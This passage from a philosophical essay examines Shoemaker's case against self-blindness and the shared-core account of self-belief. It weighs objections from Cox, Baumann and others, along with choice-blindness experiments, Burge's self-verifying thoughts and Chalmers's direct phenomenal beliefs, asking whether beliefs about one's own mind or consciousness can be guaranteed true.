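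Even if George's behaviour is perfect, he may lack the kind of self-knowledge that other people have. Shoemaker was not a behaviourist, and he said only that he was "tempted to say" that a creature knows its own beliefs if everything is as if it does. *Rationalism* (2015), a handout from the same MIT seminar as Byrne and Paul's, questions this inference because people sometimes invent accounts of their own minds and others tend to believe them. Byrne and Paul suggest that George may have found a way to fake self-knowledge.

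They also argue that even if George had real self-knowledge, that would prove little about anyone else. People with red-green colour blindness use other cues to apply the words "red" and "green", and they do it so well that many don't know they are colour-blind until they take a special test, and the condition went undiscovered until 1798. Their success hardly shows that other people lack colour vision. Similarly, George's reasoning may be a backup that any rational person could use if her inner sense failed.

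Kind (2003), in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox*, argues that Shoemaker conflates self-knowledge with introspective awareness. George may well know what he believes, but the third-person evidence available to him is enough to explain why he avoids Moore's absurd sentences. Since a self-blind person lacks only introspective awareness, George could have a good deal of self-knowledge and still be self-blind. This seems right, and it seriously weakens the argument from Moore's paradox.

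### Acting on a belief and revising it

George also acts on what he believes. If he believes that the bridge is closed, he takes another road. In 2009, Shoemaker described how someone in George's position could get from there to a statement about himself, and he called the reasoning the "zany argument". It runs roughly as follows:

1. The bridge is closed, so other things being equal, it is in anyone's interest to act on the assumption that it is closed.
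2. I will therefore act as someone who believes that the bridge is closed would act.
3. Other people can cooperate with me better if they know how I am going to act.
4. So it would be useful to tell them, "I believe that the bridge is closed."

Hardly anyone thinks like this, and Shoemaker did not suppose that people do. He argued that George, with only the first-order belief, normal intelligence, rationality and the right concepts, can behave exactly like someone with a self-belief. A separate self-belief, supplied by an inner sense, would not change his behaviour. *A guide to Shoemaker’s ‘Self-knowledge and inner sense’* offers one reading on which Shoemaker is suggesting that it would be bizarre for evolution to have produced a faculty with no function.

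Fricke (2018), in *Reasoning and Self-Knowledge*, denies that the zany argument explains how George could come to know what he believes. One difficulty is that step 4 gives him a reason to *say* that he believes the bridge is closed, and a sentence can be useful without being true. The point about redundancy is more promising, because it suggests that the first-order belief might already do what the self-belief would do. But it is not conclusive, because George could have a redundant self-belief, just as most people have a second kidney they could live without.

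Shoemaker's other argument about belief concerns changing one's mind. Suppose George believes that the train has left, and that if it has left, the platform is empty. He then sees a crowd on the platform. Shoemaker argues that to change his mind, George must notice that the three propositions are inconsistent and also be aware that he believes them, or is disposed to, or at least has some reason to. Without this awareness, he would have to conclude that the facts themselves were inconsistent. Noticing the inconsistency is not enough, since most sets of inconsistent propositions are no concern of his.

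Fricke thinks this confuses what makes the inconsistency a problem for George with what George has to know to see the problem. A figure is a circle only if all its points are the same distance from a centre, but someone can recognise a circle by comparing it with a sample, without knowing anything about distances. George need only notice that each of the three propositions is well supported and that they cannot all be true. He can then ask whether the train has left, which is a question about the train, not about his beliefs. A dog that hears its food bag rustle and gets no food also revises its expectations, presumably without any beliefs about its beliefs.

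Shoemaker conceded that some revision is automatic. But he insisted that people sometimes have to investigate, by collecting data or running experiments, and that this makes sense only if they know which of their beliefs are in question. Fricke replies that scientists record their hypotheses in notes and publications, which anyone can read. So even if investigation requires people to know what they believe, they need not know it by introspection. Fricke also points out that the argument would at best show that rational people have self-knowledge, not how they get it.

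### Pain and visual experience

Shoemaker begins his argument about pain by asking whether a man who is self-blind to pain finds his pains unpleasant. If he does, he might go to the cupboard for aspirin because of their unpleasantness, but he could not say why he was going, and Shoemaker doubts that he would then count as an agent who finds his pains unpleasant. If the pains are unpleasant but he does not find them so, then in Shoemaker's words "his pains hurt, but they don't hurt him". Shoemaker calls this nonsense. If it were possible, many apparently innocent pastimes might be extremely unpleasant without anyone noticing.

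The MIT handout points out that doctors call a certain disorder "chronic insensitivity to pain" rather than "chronic painlessness", which suggests that patients have pains they cannot feel, but the name of a disease is weak evidence. A more serious limitation is that Shoemaker's argument connects pain with minding it, and a dog can mind a pain without believing anything about it. To believe that it is in pain, a creature also needs at least the concept of pain.

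Shoemaker also discusses visual experience, which is closer to the question of whether someone can be certain that she is conscious. He imagines a woman who is self-blind to how things look to her. When she sees a white wall in red light and knows about the light, her brain automatically gives her the correct judgement that the wall is white. If nobody had told her about the light, she could not say that the wall looked red, whereas an ordinary person could, even though they might not know its colour either. Shoemaker accepts that there could be such a woman, but denies that she would have visual experiences in the sense that other people do. The *guide* objects that the example shows only that her condition would be detectable. Someone who thinks she has experiences she cannot report will want a further argument, and it is hard to see one that does not assume Shoemaker's conclusion.

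### Explaining why self-blindness is impossible

Many philosophers find it hard to imagine a rational person who is self-blind, whatever they think of the arguments about George. Parrott, who rejects constitutivism, grants that no such person could exist. But he asks why, and the answer need not lie in the nature of belief.

The *guide* illustrates this with the human lifespan. Necessarily, anyone who is human and short-lived by our standards lives for less than 120 years. But it is not in the nature of human beings to die before 120, since they might have lived to 200 on average. The sentence is necessarily true only because of the words "short-lived by our standards". Shoemaker's claim about George is also restricted, since George is rational and has the concept of belief. Perhaps nobody counts as having that concept unless she can apply it to herself without watching her own behaviour.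 Self-blindness would then be impossible because of what it takes to have the concept, even if beliefs were separate from self-beliefs.

Parrott's explanation appeals to rationality. He imagines noticing that he keeps checking his locks and looking over his shoulder. This is good evidence that he believes his neighbourhood is unsafe, but not that it is unsafe. If he learned about all his beliefs this way, he would have to regard each of them as possibly unconnected to his view of the evidence. A rational person cannot regard her beliefs in general like that, so she needs some other access to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Stoljar makes the connection even tighter by including among the rules of rationality a principle that someone in a conscious state will, under further conditions, believe that she is in it. Critics doubt that people are rational in such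 a demanding sense.

If Parrott is right, a rational person will be disposed to form true beliefs about her attitudes, but those beliefs will still be distinct from the attitudes. A detecting mechanism might even give her the access that rationality requires. Step 1 of Shoemaker's argument would then be false, because inner perception would be compatible with the impossibility of self-blindness.

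The argument has another limitation, which matters more for self-certainty. It shows at most that a rational person has introspective access to the mental states she is in, not that she never believes she is in a state she isn't in. So even a fully successful argument against self-blindness would not rule out Reason's false YES. Shoemaker has to rely on his positive account to do that.

### Core and total realisers

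Shoemaker's positive account begins by distinguishing two senses of "the realiser" of a mental state. Suppose a certain pattern of firing occurs in a woman's visual cortex when she sees something red, and stops when she looks away. This pattern is the core realiser of her perception of red. But it plays this role only because her cortex is connected in the right way to her eyes and to the parts of her brain that control speech and action. The same pattern in tissue in a dish would not be a perception of anything. The total realiser is the pattern together with all the facts that enable it to play its role. The core realiser is therefore always a proper part of the total realiser, meaning a part that is less than the whole.

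This distinction allows two mental states to share one core. A physical state might play one role because of certain connections, and a second role because of those connections plus others. In 1994, Shoemaker proposed two ways a first-order state and the self-belief about it might be related.

The overlap proposal, as one could call it, is that a mental state and the belief about it have different cores but overlapping total realisers. The core of a pain might tend to cause the core of the belief that one is in pain, through wiring that belongs to both total realisers. Shoemaker thought it would then be part of the essence of pain that it tends to produce the belief in certain circumstances.

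On the shared-core proposal, a first-order state and the belief that one is in it have the same core, and the total realiser of the state is a proper part of the total realiser of the belief. Shoemaker thought this plausible for beliefs about one's own beliefs.

A little set notation makes the difference clear. Let M be the belief that it is raining and B the self-belief that one believes it is raining. Let c be their shared core, a the background facts that let c play the role of M, and r the person's rationality, intelligence and concepts. On the shared-core proposal, the total realisers are:

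M: {c, a}

B: {c, a, r}

A person has a mental state when everything in its total realiser is present. The main possibilities are these:

| c | a | r | M | B | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | present | yes | yes | A rational adult who believes that it is raining |
| present | present | absent | yes | no | A dog that believes it is raining |
| absent | present | present | no | no | A rational adult who does not believe that it is raining |
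| present | absent | present | no | no | A brain in which different wiring gives c a different role |

No row contains B without M, and none could, because everything in {c, a} is also in {c, a, r}. But M occurs without B when r is missing. So:

B → M

(M ∧ r) → B

The top line is infallibility, and the bottom line is self-intimation for people who have r. If the woman's belief fits this proposal, it must be true. No fault elsewhere in her brain could leave her with B but without M, because a fault that removed M would have to remove c or some of a, and that would remove B too.

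The overlap proposal offers nothing of the kind. If s is the part that the total realisers have in common, they are:

M: {c₁, s}

B: {c₂, s}

B can occur without M, because c₂ and s can be present without c₁, and M can occur without B, because c₁ and s can be present without c₂. This is true even if s includes the wiring through which c₁ normally causes c₂, since the wiring might fail and something else might cause c₂. Reason's second world, where the system answers YES but is not conscious, is therefore still possible. To guarantee its own correctness, the self-belief has to include everything that makes up the first-order state, not just share some of its physical basis.

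Shoemaker needs every possible realiser of the self-belief (B) to include a realiser of the first-order state (M). If some quite different physical state could play the role of B without including any realiser of M, then B would not entail M, even if the two always shared a core in human beings. Parrott thinks Shoemaker clearly intended a necessary connection of this sort. The *guide* raises the questions of how two states could necessarily share a core unless they also had the same role, and whether philosophers should worry about arguments that draw conclusions about how brains must work without any experiments.

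### What rationality adds

In the shared-core proposal, r stands for several conditions. Shoemaker wrote that beliefs about one's beliefs and desires are "nothing over and above" those states plus a certain degree of rationality, intelligence and conceptual capacity. Cox adds that the person must have some interest in the question, since a perfectly rational woman may believe that it is about to rain without ever having wondered whether she believes it.

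Cox's main criticism, which he credits in its essentials to Kind, is that "rational" has two meanings here. It might mean that someone actually conforms to the principles of rationality. One of these may well be that if she believes something and is interested in whether she does, she should believe that she believes it. But then having the self-belief is part of being rational, so being rational cannot also be part of having the self-belief. Cox compares this to paying taxes, which is part of obeying the law even though obeying the law is not part of paying taxes. Parrott has a related worry. If M is a proper part of B, B must have some other part, and rationality is an obvious candidate. But if holding true self-beliefs is part of being rational, then rationality and the self-belief would each be part of the other.

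"Rational" might instead mean *disposed* to conform to the principles. Shoemaker probably meant this, because he compared a person's rationality to the dryness of the powder in a bomb. This reading avoids the circle. But even when someone lights the fuse and nothing interferes, dry powder explodes because of the laws of nature, not as a matter of strict necessity. Cox argues that M and a rational disposition likewise do not strictly guarantee B.

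Both problems concern the step from M to B. They don't affect B → M, because B includes M as long as c and a are part of B's total realiser, whatever else is part of it. But Shoemaker included c and a largely because M and r together seemed to be enough for B. If they aren't, or are enough only because "rational" already covers the self-belief, he needs another reason to think that the self-belief includes the first-order state.

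Cox thinks there is a better one, partly implicit in Shoemaker's own work. Self-beliefs come and go with the states they are about. If Jane stops believing that it is about to rain, she also stops believing that she believes it. We would expect this if a single state played both roles. If there were two states, the first would have to keep the second going, much as a switch has to stay on for a light to stay on. That is possible, but it is an extra assumption, and such causal links sometimes break, so people would occasionally have self-beliefs that outlived the beliefs they were about. Cox says nobody has observed any among introspective beliefs. He also thinks one state in two roles would be more economical than two states.

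This argument is more useful than anything about George because it bears directly on whether B can occur without M. But it is hard to say how much evidence the lack of observed strays provides, since a woman with a stray self-belief would sincerely report a belief she no longer had, and most people would take her word for it. Cox also regards the shared core as an empirical hypothesis that a sufficiently advanced cognitive science could test. It might be true of human beings and false of Martians whose self-beliefs had separate cores. The humans would then have a truth guarantee, and the Martians could have the same self-beliefs without one.

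### The 2009 version and the possibility of error

In *Self-Intimation and Second-Order Belief* (2009), Shoemaker restated the shared-core idea for standing beliefs. A standing belief is one that a person has even when she is not thinking about it, as she may believe in her sleep that Paris is in France. Part of having this belief is being ready to reason and act on the assumption that it is true when the matter comes up. In someone with enough rationality and the right concepts, the belief becomes part of a larger state, the standing belief that she believes it, so she cannot lose the first-order belief and keep the self-belief.

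Shoemaker even wondered whether we need to postulate standing self-beliefs in addition to first-order beliefs. In a passage that Cox quotes, he observes that someone with an available belief will judge that she has it whenever the question arises. The first-order belief seems to produce this judgement. The example of George and the closed bridge illustrates the same point, which fits the part-whole account, on which the self-belief adds no second core.

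The account fits beliefs best. Shoemaker thought that his arguments against self-blindness extended, with qualifications, to desires and intentions, but the MIT handout raises the question of whether these have equivalents of Moore's paradox. "I'll be there, but I don't intend to be there" sounds absurd, but people often say, without any absurdity, that a run is highly desirable and that they don't feel like one.

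Sensations are even harder to explain, because Shoemaker's account applies only to states defined by their functional roles, and the way an experience feels may not be defined that way. He thought that two people could look at the same tomato under the same conditions and have experiences that felt different, without either misperceiving its colour. He defended functionalism against the threat this seems to pose, but if his defence fails, roles and realisers do not explain how people know what their experiences are like. Cox leaves conscious experience aside and suggests that it may require different arguments. So the belief that one is conscious, which is the one that matters for self-certainty, falls outside the best-supported part of the theory.

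According to the MIT handout, Shoemaker held in 2009 that nobody can falsely believe that she believes something. He made this claim only about beliefs. In apparent counterexamples, he thought, the person has contradictory beliefs. A man who says he believes that flying is safe, but grips the armrest throughout the flight, would believe both that it is safe and that it isn't. He would therefore be right that he believes it is safe.

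The shared core does not rule out the opposite mistake: the same man might believe that he does *not* think flying is dangerous, when he does. That belief is different from B, and it need not include the belief that flying is dangerous. Nor did Shoemaker say that people can be certain of their self-beliefs. He declined to support the Cartesian picture, in which judgements about one's own mind express "a super-certain kind of knowledge", fit to be the foundation for everything else.

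## Whether a shared basis rules out false beliefs about oneself

If a self-belief contains the state it is about, nobody can have the self-belief without the state, yet some people seem to. In a passage that Golob quotes in *Self-Knowledge, Transparency and Self-Authorship*, Christopher Peacocke describes an academic who judges that undergraduate degrees from other countries are as good as those from her own. She has excellent reasons for this judgement and relies on them when she argues for it, but her hiring decisions and recommendations may show that she doesn't really believe it. Her judgement, which is an event, has apparently failed to produce a belief, which is a standing state. If a colleague asked whether she believed the degrees were equally good, she would sincerely say yes, and she would seem to be wrong.

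### Two beliefs instead of a mistake

Shoemaker would say that the academic believes that the degrees are equal and also believes that they are not. Her belief about herself is then true but incomplete. *Self-Intimation and Second-Order Belief* allows that she may still wrongly take the belief she professes to be her dominant one, if she doesn't realise that she has a stronger belief that contradicts it.

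This reply depends on the evidence that she has the belief she claims, and there is plenty. She gives reasons for the belief, draws conclusions from it, and would presumably correct a colleague who sneered at a foreign degree. She may not even have contradictory beliefs. *If You Believe You Believe, You Believe* (Baumann 2017) discusses a parachutist who is convinced that jumping is not dangerous but one day cannot bring herself to jump. She might have a hidden belief that it is dangerous, or she might just be afraid. The academic may likewise be acting out of habit or unease, in which case her only belief on the subject is the one she claims.

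All this assumes that sincere speech and conscious reasoning are enough for belief. Marley-Payne argues in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* that cases of conflicting behaviour show that belief cannot be constituted both by its connection with speech and by its connection with action. Intellectualists give priority to speech and conscious judgement, so they would say that the academic believes what she says. If action has priority, she doesn't believe it, and she is mistaken in believing that she does.

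Shoemaker cannot simply side with the intellectualists. On his account, a person with an available belief is ready to assent to it, reason from it and let it guide her behaviour, and the academic does only the first two. The MIT handout adds that, for Shoemaker, other forces such as self-deception can block the tendency to act on a belief, so perhaps the academic has the tendency but it is blocked. This is a reasonable explanation of a single lapse on a hiring committee, but if it also covers a whole career, it is hard to see what would count as lacking the belief.

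Schwitzgebel gives a similar example in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010). Juliet professes that the races are equally intelligent, but an insightful comment surprises her more when it comes from a black student, and she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black job applicant is intelligent. As Baumann notes, Schwitzgebel treats people like Juliet as in-between cases, who neither clearly have nor clearly lack the belief. This may be the most awkward verdict for a constitutivist, because if the self-belief includes the first-order belief, it should be equally unclear whether Juliet believes that she believes the races are equally intelligent. But if she has never noticed her bias, she may be fully convinced that she believes this.

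Even where Shoemaker's reply works, he accepts that the academic may be wrong about which of her beliefs will decide the next appointment. She has good reason to care about this, so the reply gives her less than she might have hoped for.

### Self-deception

Suppose a man finds a lump, tells everyone that he is healthy, and changes the subject whenever his wife mentions a doctor. Shoemaker's view of such cases has support from philosophers who were not trying to defend constitutivism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* describes a traditional model on which deceiving oneself is like deceiving someone else. A deceiver believes the truth and gets the victim to believe the opposite, so someone who deceives himself has both beliefs. On this model, the man is right that he believes he is healthy, although he also believes that he is ill.

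Critics of the traditional model object that beliefs are supposed to guide what people think and do. If the man believes both that he is ill and that he isn't, his beliefs do little to explain why he avoids the doctor. *Deception About the Self* (2001) offers a different account, on which the central cases involve a false belief about one's own psychological state. The man might believe that he is ill, hope that he is well, and mistake the hope for a belief, which is the sort of error Shoemaker thought impossible.

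We can decide between these accounts by looking at what the man does when nobody is asking about his health. If he books a mountain trek for next summer and lets his life insurance lapse, he probably does believe that he is healthy. If the only sign of that belief is that he assures his wife he is healthy, the main reason to attribute it to him is to preserve the theory. There are probably real people of both kinds, and one person of the second kind is enough to refute the claim that self-beliefs are always true.

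### Can a self-belief make itself true?

Baumann argues that this sort of error is impossible. His argument does not depend on realisers or on the person being rational. Suppose a woman thinks that she believes it is raining.

1. She cannot think this without being aware of the question of whether it is raining.
2. She must therefore think that it is raining, think that it isn't, or leave the question open.
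3. If she thinks that it isn't, her whole thought is "I believe that it is raining, but it isn't." If she leaves the question open, it is "I believe that it is raining, but whether it is raining is unsettled."
4. Both thoughts express mistrust of her own belief. Baumann follows Wittgenstein in holding that people can mistrust their senses but not their own beliefs, so she cannot have either thought.
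5. She therefore thinks that it is raining, which means that her self-belief is true.

Step 4 is the weak one, because people do seem to have such thoughts. Baumann gives the example of Jill, who has no belief that her parents abandoned her for a time when she was three. Her psychiatrist points to her behaviour and persuades her that she has this belief but has repressed it. One would expect her to think, "Apparently I believe that they abandoned me, but they didn't." Baumann replies that when Jill accepts the diagnosis, she comes to believe that her parents abandoned her. If she was already convinced that they never did, she now has contradictory beliefs, unless one displaces the other.

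This is hard to accept, because the psychiatrist has told Jill about her mind and has given her very little reason to think that her parents went anywhere. Cox's simpler answer is to concede that a self-belief reached by inference is distinct from the state it is about, just as a belief about someone else's mind is. Constitutivism applies only to introspective beliefs, so Jill's belief about herself can be false without affecting it.

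Another of Baumann's examples is harder to set aside in this way. Jack grew up in a religious family, moved to a big city, and slowly lost his faith without noticing. When someone asks whether he believes in God, he says that of course he does. Then he thinks about it and takes his answer back. According to Baumann, Jack regained his faith when he gave his first answer and lost it again a moment later. Nothing else suggests that he did, and this explanation gives him the belief only for as long as the theory requires it.

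Jack very much seems to have a stray self-belief, one that remains after the belief it was about is gone. Cox says that nobody has observed a stray among introspective beliefs, and he could reply, perhaps correctly, that Jack answered from memory rather than introspection. But if every apparent stray turns out not to be introspective, the absence of introspective strays is no longer much evidence that self-beliefs contain the states they are about.

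### Ice taken for heat

Appealing to contradictory beliefs doesn't help explain the captured spy, who expects a hot iron, is touched with an ice cube, and for a moment believes that he is in pain. Pain isn't a belief, so he could believe both that he is in pain and that he isn't without being in pain.

A constitutivist might say instead that the spy really was in pain. This is more plausible than it sounds, because something touched his skin, he recoiled, and he badly wanted it to stop, which is a good part of the causal role that functionalists assign to pain. But he might say afterwards that he had felt only cold, and it would be odd to reject his report because of a theory of self-knowledge.

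Shoemaker's overlap proposal already allows someone to believe they are in pain when they are not, so he did not need to explain the spy case away. The case is a greater problem for someone who wants to use constitutivism to secure certainty about experience.

Other philosophers argue that beliefs about sensations are guaranteed to be true under special conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, acquaintance theorists hold that people can be directly aware of their experiences. Most of them concede that people have false beliefs about their experiences. But someone can also attend to the quality of an itch and think "I'm now experiencing *this* quality", where the itchiness itself fixes what "this" refers to. She could not have that thought in the same way without the itch. The spy's thought is different, because he is braced for a burn and applies the ordinary concept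 of pain. The trouble is that he might well have said at the time that he was attending very closely to his sensation.

### Choices that people did not make

Psychologists have produced mistaken self-attributions in the laboratory, as *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005) reports. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by mentioning features that only the rejected face had. The experimenters called this "choice blindness".

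In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues describe a similar trick they tried during a Swedish general election campaign. They gave 162 voters a survey on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, then secretly altered the answers so that each voter's total score fell in the opposite camp. The voters detected no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% accepted the altered score. When the experimenters asked the voters again how they intended to vote, up to 48% were willing to consider switching coalitions.

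Later studies have found the same basic effect. Fumihiko Taya and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, repeated the face experiment on computers. Fewer than half of their participants detected any swap, and their later ratings shifted towards the faces they had supposedly chosen. Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, altered the answers of 140 people, who corrected only about half of the alterations. Their attitudes moved towards the false answers and were still different a week later. The shift was considerably larger among those who had given arguments for the altered answers. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same results.

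A participant who says "I chose her because of her smile" is wrong about what she did a minute ago. But constitutivism doesn't cover beliefs about past choices. The experiments count against it only if she also falsely believes that she *now* prefers this face, or now supports the policy on the altered form.

Someone who finds an unexpected answer on her own form may defend it to avoid a fuss, without believing that it reflects her view. Her report about herself would then be false, but she wouldn't have a false belief about herself. Such politeness probably doesn't explain most of the results, though, since we wouldn't expect it to change people's attitudes a week later.

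The lasting changes suggest another interpretation, which suits constitutivists better. A voter's attitude may already have changed by the time she endorsed the altered answer, so that her self-belief was true, as Baumann's argument predicts. But she may equally have accepted that she held the view, argued for it, and only then come to hold it. Her self-belief would have been false until then. The experimenters measured attitudes afterwards, not when voters endorsed the answers, so their results do not decide between these possibilities.

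The results do make Shoemaker's account less attractive in one respect. On that account the first-order belief comes first, but these voters seem to have changed their first-order beliefs to match a piece of paper that misrepresented their views.

### Another state in the same role

Suppose that every one of these cases has a good explanation and that no human being has ever had a false introspective belief about her own beliefs. It would not follow that such beliefs are impossible, because in some other system a different physical state might play the role of the self-belief. If B is the self-belief and M the first-order state, the truth guarantee needs:

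□∀x (x plays the role of B → x includes something that plays the role of M)

Suppose a woman has an implant that keeps a register of her beliefs. When she comes to believe that it is raining, the implant adds an entry. The entry makes her say yes when asked whether she has that belief, and she uses it to explain and predict her own behaviour. Later she loses the belief, but a fault leaves the entry in place. If the entry plays the role of a self-belief, she now has a false one. Her neighbour could not make this mistake because his self-beliefs share a core with his first-order beliefs, so his guarantee comes from how he is built rather than from the nature of self-belief.

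The best constitutivist reply concerns the roles of the two beliefs. Someone who believes that she believes it is raining will normally also take an umbrella, so perhaps the role of the self-belief includes readiness to act on the first-order belief. If the entry also made the woman take an umbrella, infer that the roads are wet, and so on, it would play the role of the first-order belief too, and she would believe that it was raining after all. If it did none of this, it would not be a self-belief.

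This would make the guarantee independent of anatomy. But the academic also sincerely says she has a belief, but doesn't act on it. Most people would say she believes she has it, whether or not she is right. The reply therefore requires an unusually demanding notion of self-belief, on which someone can be sure that she has a belief, and sincerely say so, without believing that she has it.

### Necessity without constitution

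Shoemaker also argued for a necessary connection on the grounds that a first-order belief and rationality together necessitate the self-belief. Cox objects that even if they do, they need not constitute it. The self-belief may instead partly constitute them, as it does if being rational includes having it, or something else may underlie all three.

According to Cox, the same problem arises if we revise the argument to say only that the person has a rational disposition and *manifests* it, because forming the self-belief is part of manifesting the disposition.

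Two facts can be necessarily connected without either constituting the other. For example, if a woman is a widow, then necessarily her husband has died. But he was never a part of her, and the two need not have shared any physical basis. Examining her body would not reveal whether he was dead.

Cox's objection removes one reason for attributing the truth guarantee to a shared physical basis, but it does not undermine the guarantee itself. His own argument for a shared basis is empirical, so it does not show that a self-belief with a separate basis is impossible.

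### Is it a belief at all?

A constitutivist can still insist that nothing counts as a self-belief unless it contains the state it is about. The implant's entry would then not be a self-belief, however closely it resembled one. Baumann similarly holds that someone who claims to think "I believe that spiders are dangerous, but they aren't" is not really ascribing a belief to herself. Strictly speaking, he says, the "belief" belongs to some part of her mind with which she does not identify.

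Functionalists classify mental states by what they do. If the entry does everything that a self-belief does, a functionalist cannot exclude it because of what it is made of. Classifying things by their composition can be legitimate, as with water, since a clear liquid that quenches thirst is not water unless it is H₂O. But a constitutivist who excludes the entry on that basis has given up the theory that allowed two mental states to share a realiser in the first place.

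The move also does little for someone in doubt. A sailor's wife who has had no news for a year knows that every widow's husband is dead, but she can't infer from this whether her own husband is alive, because she doesn't know whether she is a widow. Similarly, the woman with the sore back may learn that every genuine belief that one is in pain is true, but then she has to ask whether she has a genuine belief or only something that resembles one. That question is no easier to settle than the original one if the imitation would produce the same answers and confidence.

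The same thing happens with Reason's malformed process, which outputs YES in a system that is not conscious. A constitutivist can say that this YES is not a belief that the system is conscious, so the system has no false belief. But Reason's argument doesn't depend on the YES being a belief, because the malformed process puts the system in the evidence state YES whether or not anyone calls that state a belief.

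To rule out the false YES itself, the constitutivist must claim that the evidence state, the physical state that records the answer, includes the physical basis of consciousness. This might be true of a brain, but it is unlikely to be true of a machine that stores its answer in a single memory cell, since an engineer could set the cell to YES and switch everything else off. If "belief" were redefined so that the unconscious machine had no beliefs, the machine would not be mistaken, but the cell would still contain YES. A conscious system that had recorded YES would therefore still have to establish that its own record was of a different kind.

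## Thoughts and sentences that make themselves true

Shoemaker's guarantee depends on the physical make-up of a self-belief, so an implant or an unusual brain might defeat it. Some thoughts and sentences seem safer because the act of thinking or saying them makes them true. Anyone who says "I am uttering something now" is right, whatever is going on in their head. The sentence is still not a necessary truth, because the speaker could have kept quiet.

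Barz, in *Infallibility, Acquaintance, and Phenomenal Concepts*, calls such utterances and judgements self-verifying. A representation x is self-verifying if and only if, necessarily, x would not exist if it were not true:

□(x exists → x is true)

Infallibility has the same form, and Bojadžiev's "I can speak" is another example. Even where an act guarantees its own truth, a recording of the act may be false. Barz mentions a woman who records "I am here now" for her answering machine and switches it on only when she goes out, so callers hear a falsehood.

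### Thinking about one's own thinking

In 1988 the philosopher Tyler Burge argued that people's judgements about their current thoughts are often self-verifying. *Burge on ‘basic self-knowledge’* (2004) quotes his example, "I think (with this very thought) that writing requires concentration". Nobody can think this without thinking that writing requires concentration, because the thought about writing is part of it.

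As in Shoemaker's account, the self-belief contains what it is about. But here one thought contains another as part of its content, and it makes no difference what realises either of them, so a Martian's judgement would be as safe as a human's.

Burge wanted to explain how people can know their own thoughts if the content of those thoughts depends on their surroundings. A common example is Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes is a different substance, "twater". *Deference and Self-Knowledge* describes Smith, who is moved to Twin Earth without his knowledge. After some years, the thoughts he expresses with the word "water" are about twater. His judgements about his current thoughts are true throughout, because "water" means the same in the judgement as in the thought it contains. But if he learns that he has been moved several times, but not when, he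 cannot tell whether last year's thoughts were about water or twater. So he can be right about what he is thinking without being able to tell it apart from what he might have been thinking instead.

Paul Boghossian pointed out that Burge's guarantee also does not cover standing beliefs and desires, past thoughts, or even every current state. For example, judging that one is afraid of a dog does not make one afraid of it.

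It does not cover consciousness either. Barz observes that even a zombie might be able to judge that it is thinking a certain thought. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically just like a person but has no experiences. If a zombie can think, its judgement "I am thinking" is self-verifying, but the zombie is still not conscious. One could reply that nothing without experiences really thinks. But then anyone relying on "I am thinking" would first have to know that she was thinking in the sense that requires experiences.

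### From thinking to believing

A person can have a thought without believing it. In *Knowing Yourself is Something You Do*, Antonia Peacocke (2018) imagines a parent who suddenly thinks "my son will never be good at math" and then wonders whether they believed it or were just considering the possibility. The parent knows which thought it was, but not what attitude they took to it. Peacocke argues that people can control this attitude. Someone who intentionally judges that apples are fruit knows that she is judging, and the same mental act can be both a judgement that apples are fruit and a self-attribution of that belief.

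If so, the self-attribution cannot occur without the judgement. But the academic who judges that foreign degrees are as good as her own university's may still not believe that they are.

Alex Byrne's proposal is about belief itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Byrne thinks that people learn what they believe by following a simple pattern of reasoning:

p

So I believe that p.

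Nobody can reason from a premise without believing it, so anyone who follows this pattern reaches a true conclusion, even if she has no evidence for p. Matthew Boyle objects that the step will not look reasonable to the person taking it, since the fact that it is raining does not usually imply that she believes it is. This is a good objection if she wants a reason for her conclusion, but it doesn't cast doubt on the conclusion's truth. Another worry is that asking someone whether he believes something may create the belief. If someone asks a man whether he thinks there will be a third world war, he may make up his mind on the spot. His answer is then true of what he believes now, but it isn't evidence of what he believed a minute ago.

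Annalisa Coliva reverses Shoemaker's order, so that taking oneself to believe something can constitute believing it. This supports infallibility, because taking oneself to have the first-order belief is then enough to have it. Victoria McGeer similarly holds that people who ascribe attitudes to themselves commit themselves to behaving accordingly, and that they are good at predicting their own behaviour because "we have the power to make these 'predictions' come true".

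This is plausible for commitments. A man who sincerely says "I promise" has promised, and he does not need to check some earlier fact about himself. It also fits the Swedish voters whose attitudes moved towards the altered answers on their forms. It is less plausible if believing something requires being ready to act on it, because the man gripping his armrest can commit himself to the view that flying is safe without loosening his grip.

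The reversed view helps even less with sensations and consciousness. Deciding that one is in pain does not cause pain, and setting a memory cell to YES does not make a machine conscious. A conscious judgement that one is conscious would be true, but only because the judging was already conscious. A conscious judgement about the weather would show just as well that the judger was conscious.

### Experiences inside concepts

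A guarantee about consciousness would have to involve experience itself. Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, describes one, using Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has only ever seen in black and white. When she finally sees a ripe tomato, she can form what Chalmers calls a direct phenomenal belief:

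1. She attends to the quality of her experience.
2. She forms a concept of that quality, R. The quality itself fixes the content of the concept, so if the tomato had given her the experience that other people have when they look at grass, she would have formed a different concept.
3. By the same act of attention, she picks out the quality as "this quality".
4. She judges that this quality is R.

Her judgement cannot be false, because R gets its content from the same quality she applies it to. Chalmers suggests thinking of the concept as having a slot that the experience fills. If the experience changes quickly, the content changes with it.

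Chalmers argues that Mary's belief is informative as well as safe, because it rules out every situation in which she is having some other colour experience. One might suspect that she has only thought "this is this", but he replies that such a thought would be true in almost any situation.

But Chalmers accepts that most beliefs about experience are not direct, and that the beliefs people express by saying "I am in pain" are almost certainly fallible, because they apply a concept the person already had. On his view, the spy who took ice for hot iron might still have had a true direct belief about the cold quality. Likewise, the woman with the sore back may be infallible about *this* quality and still be wrong to call it pain.

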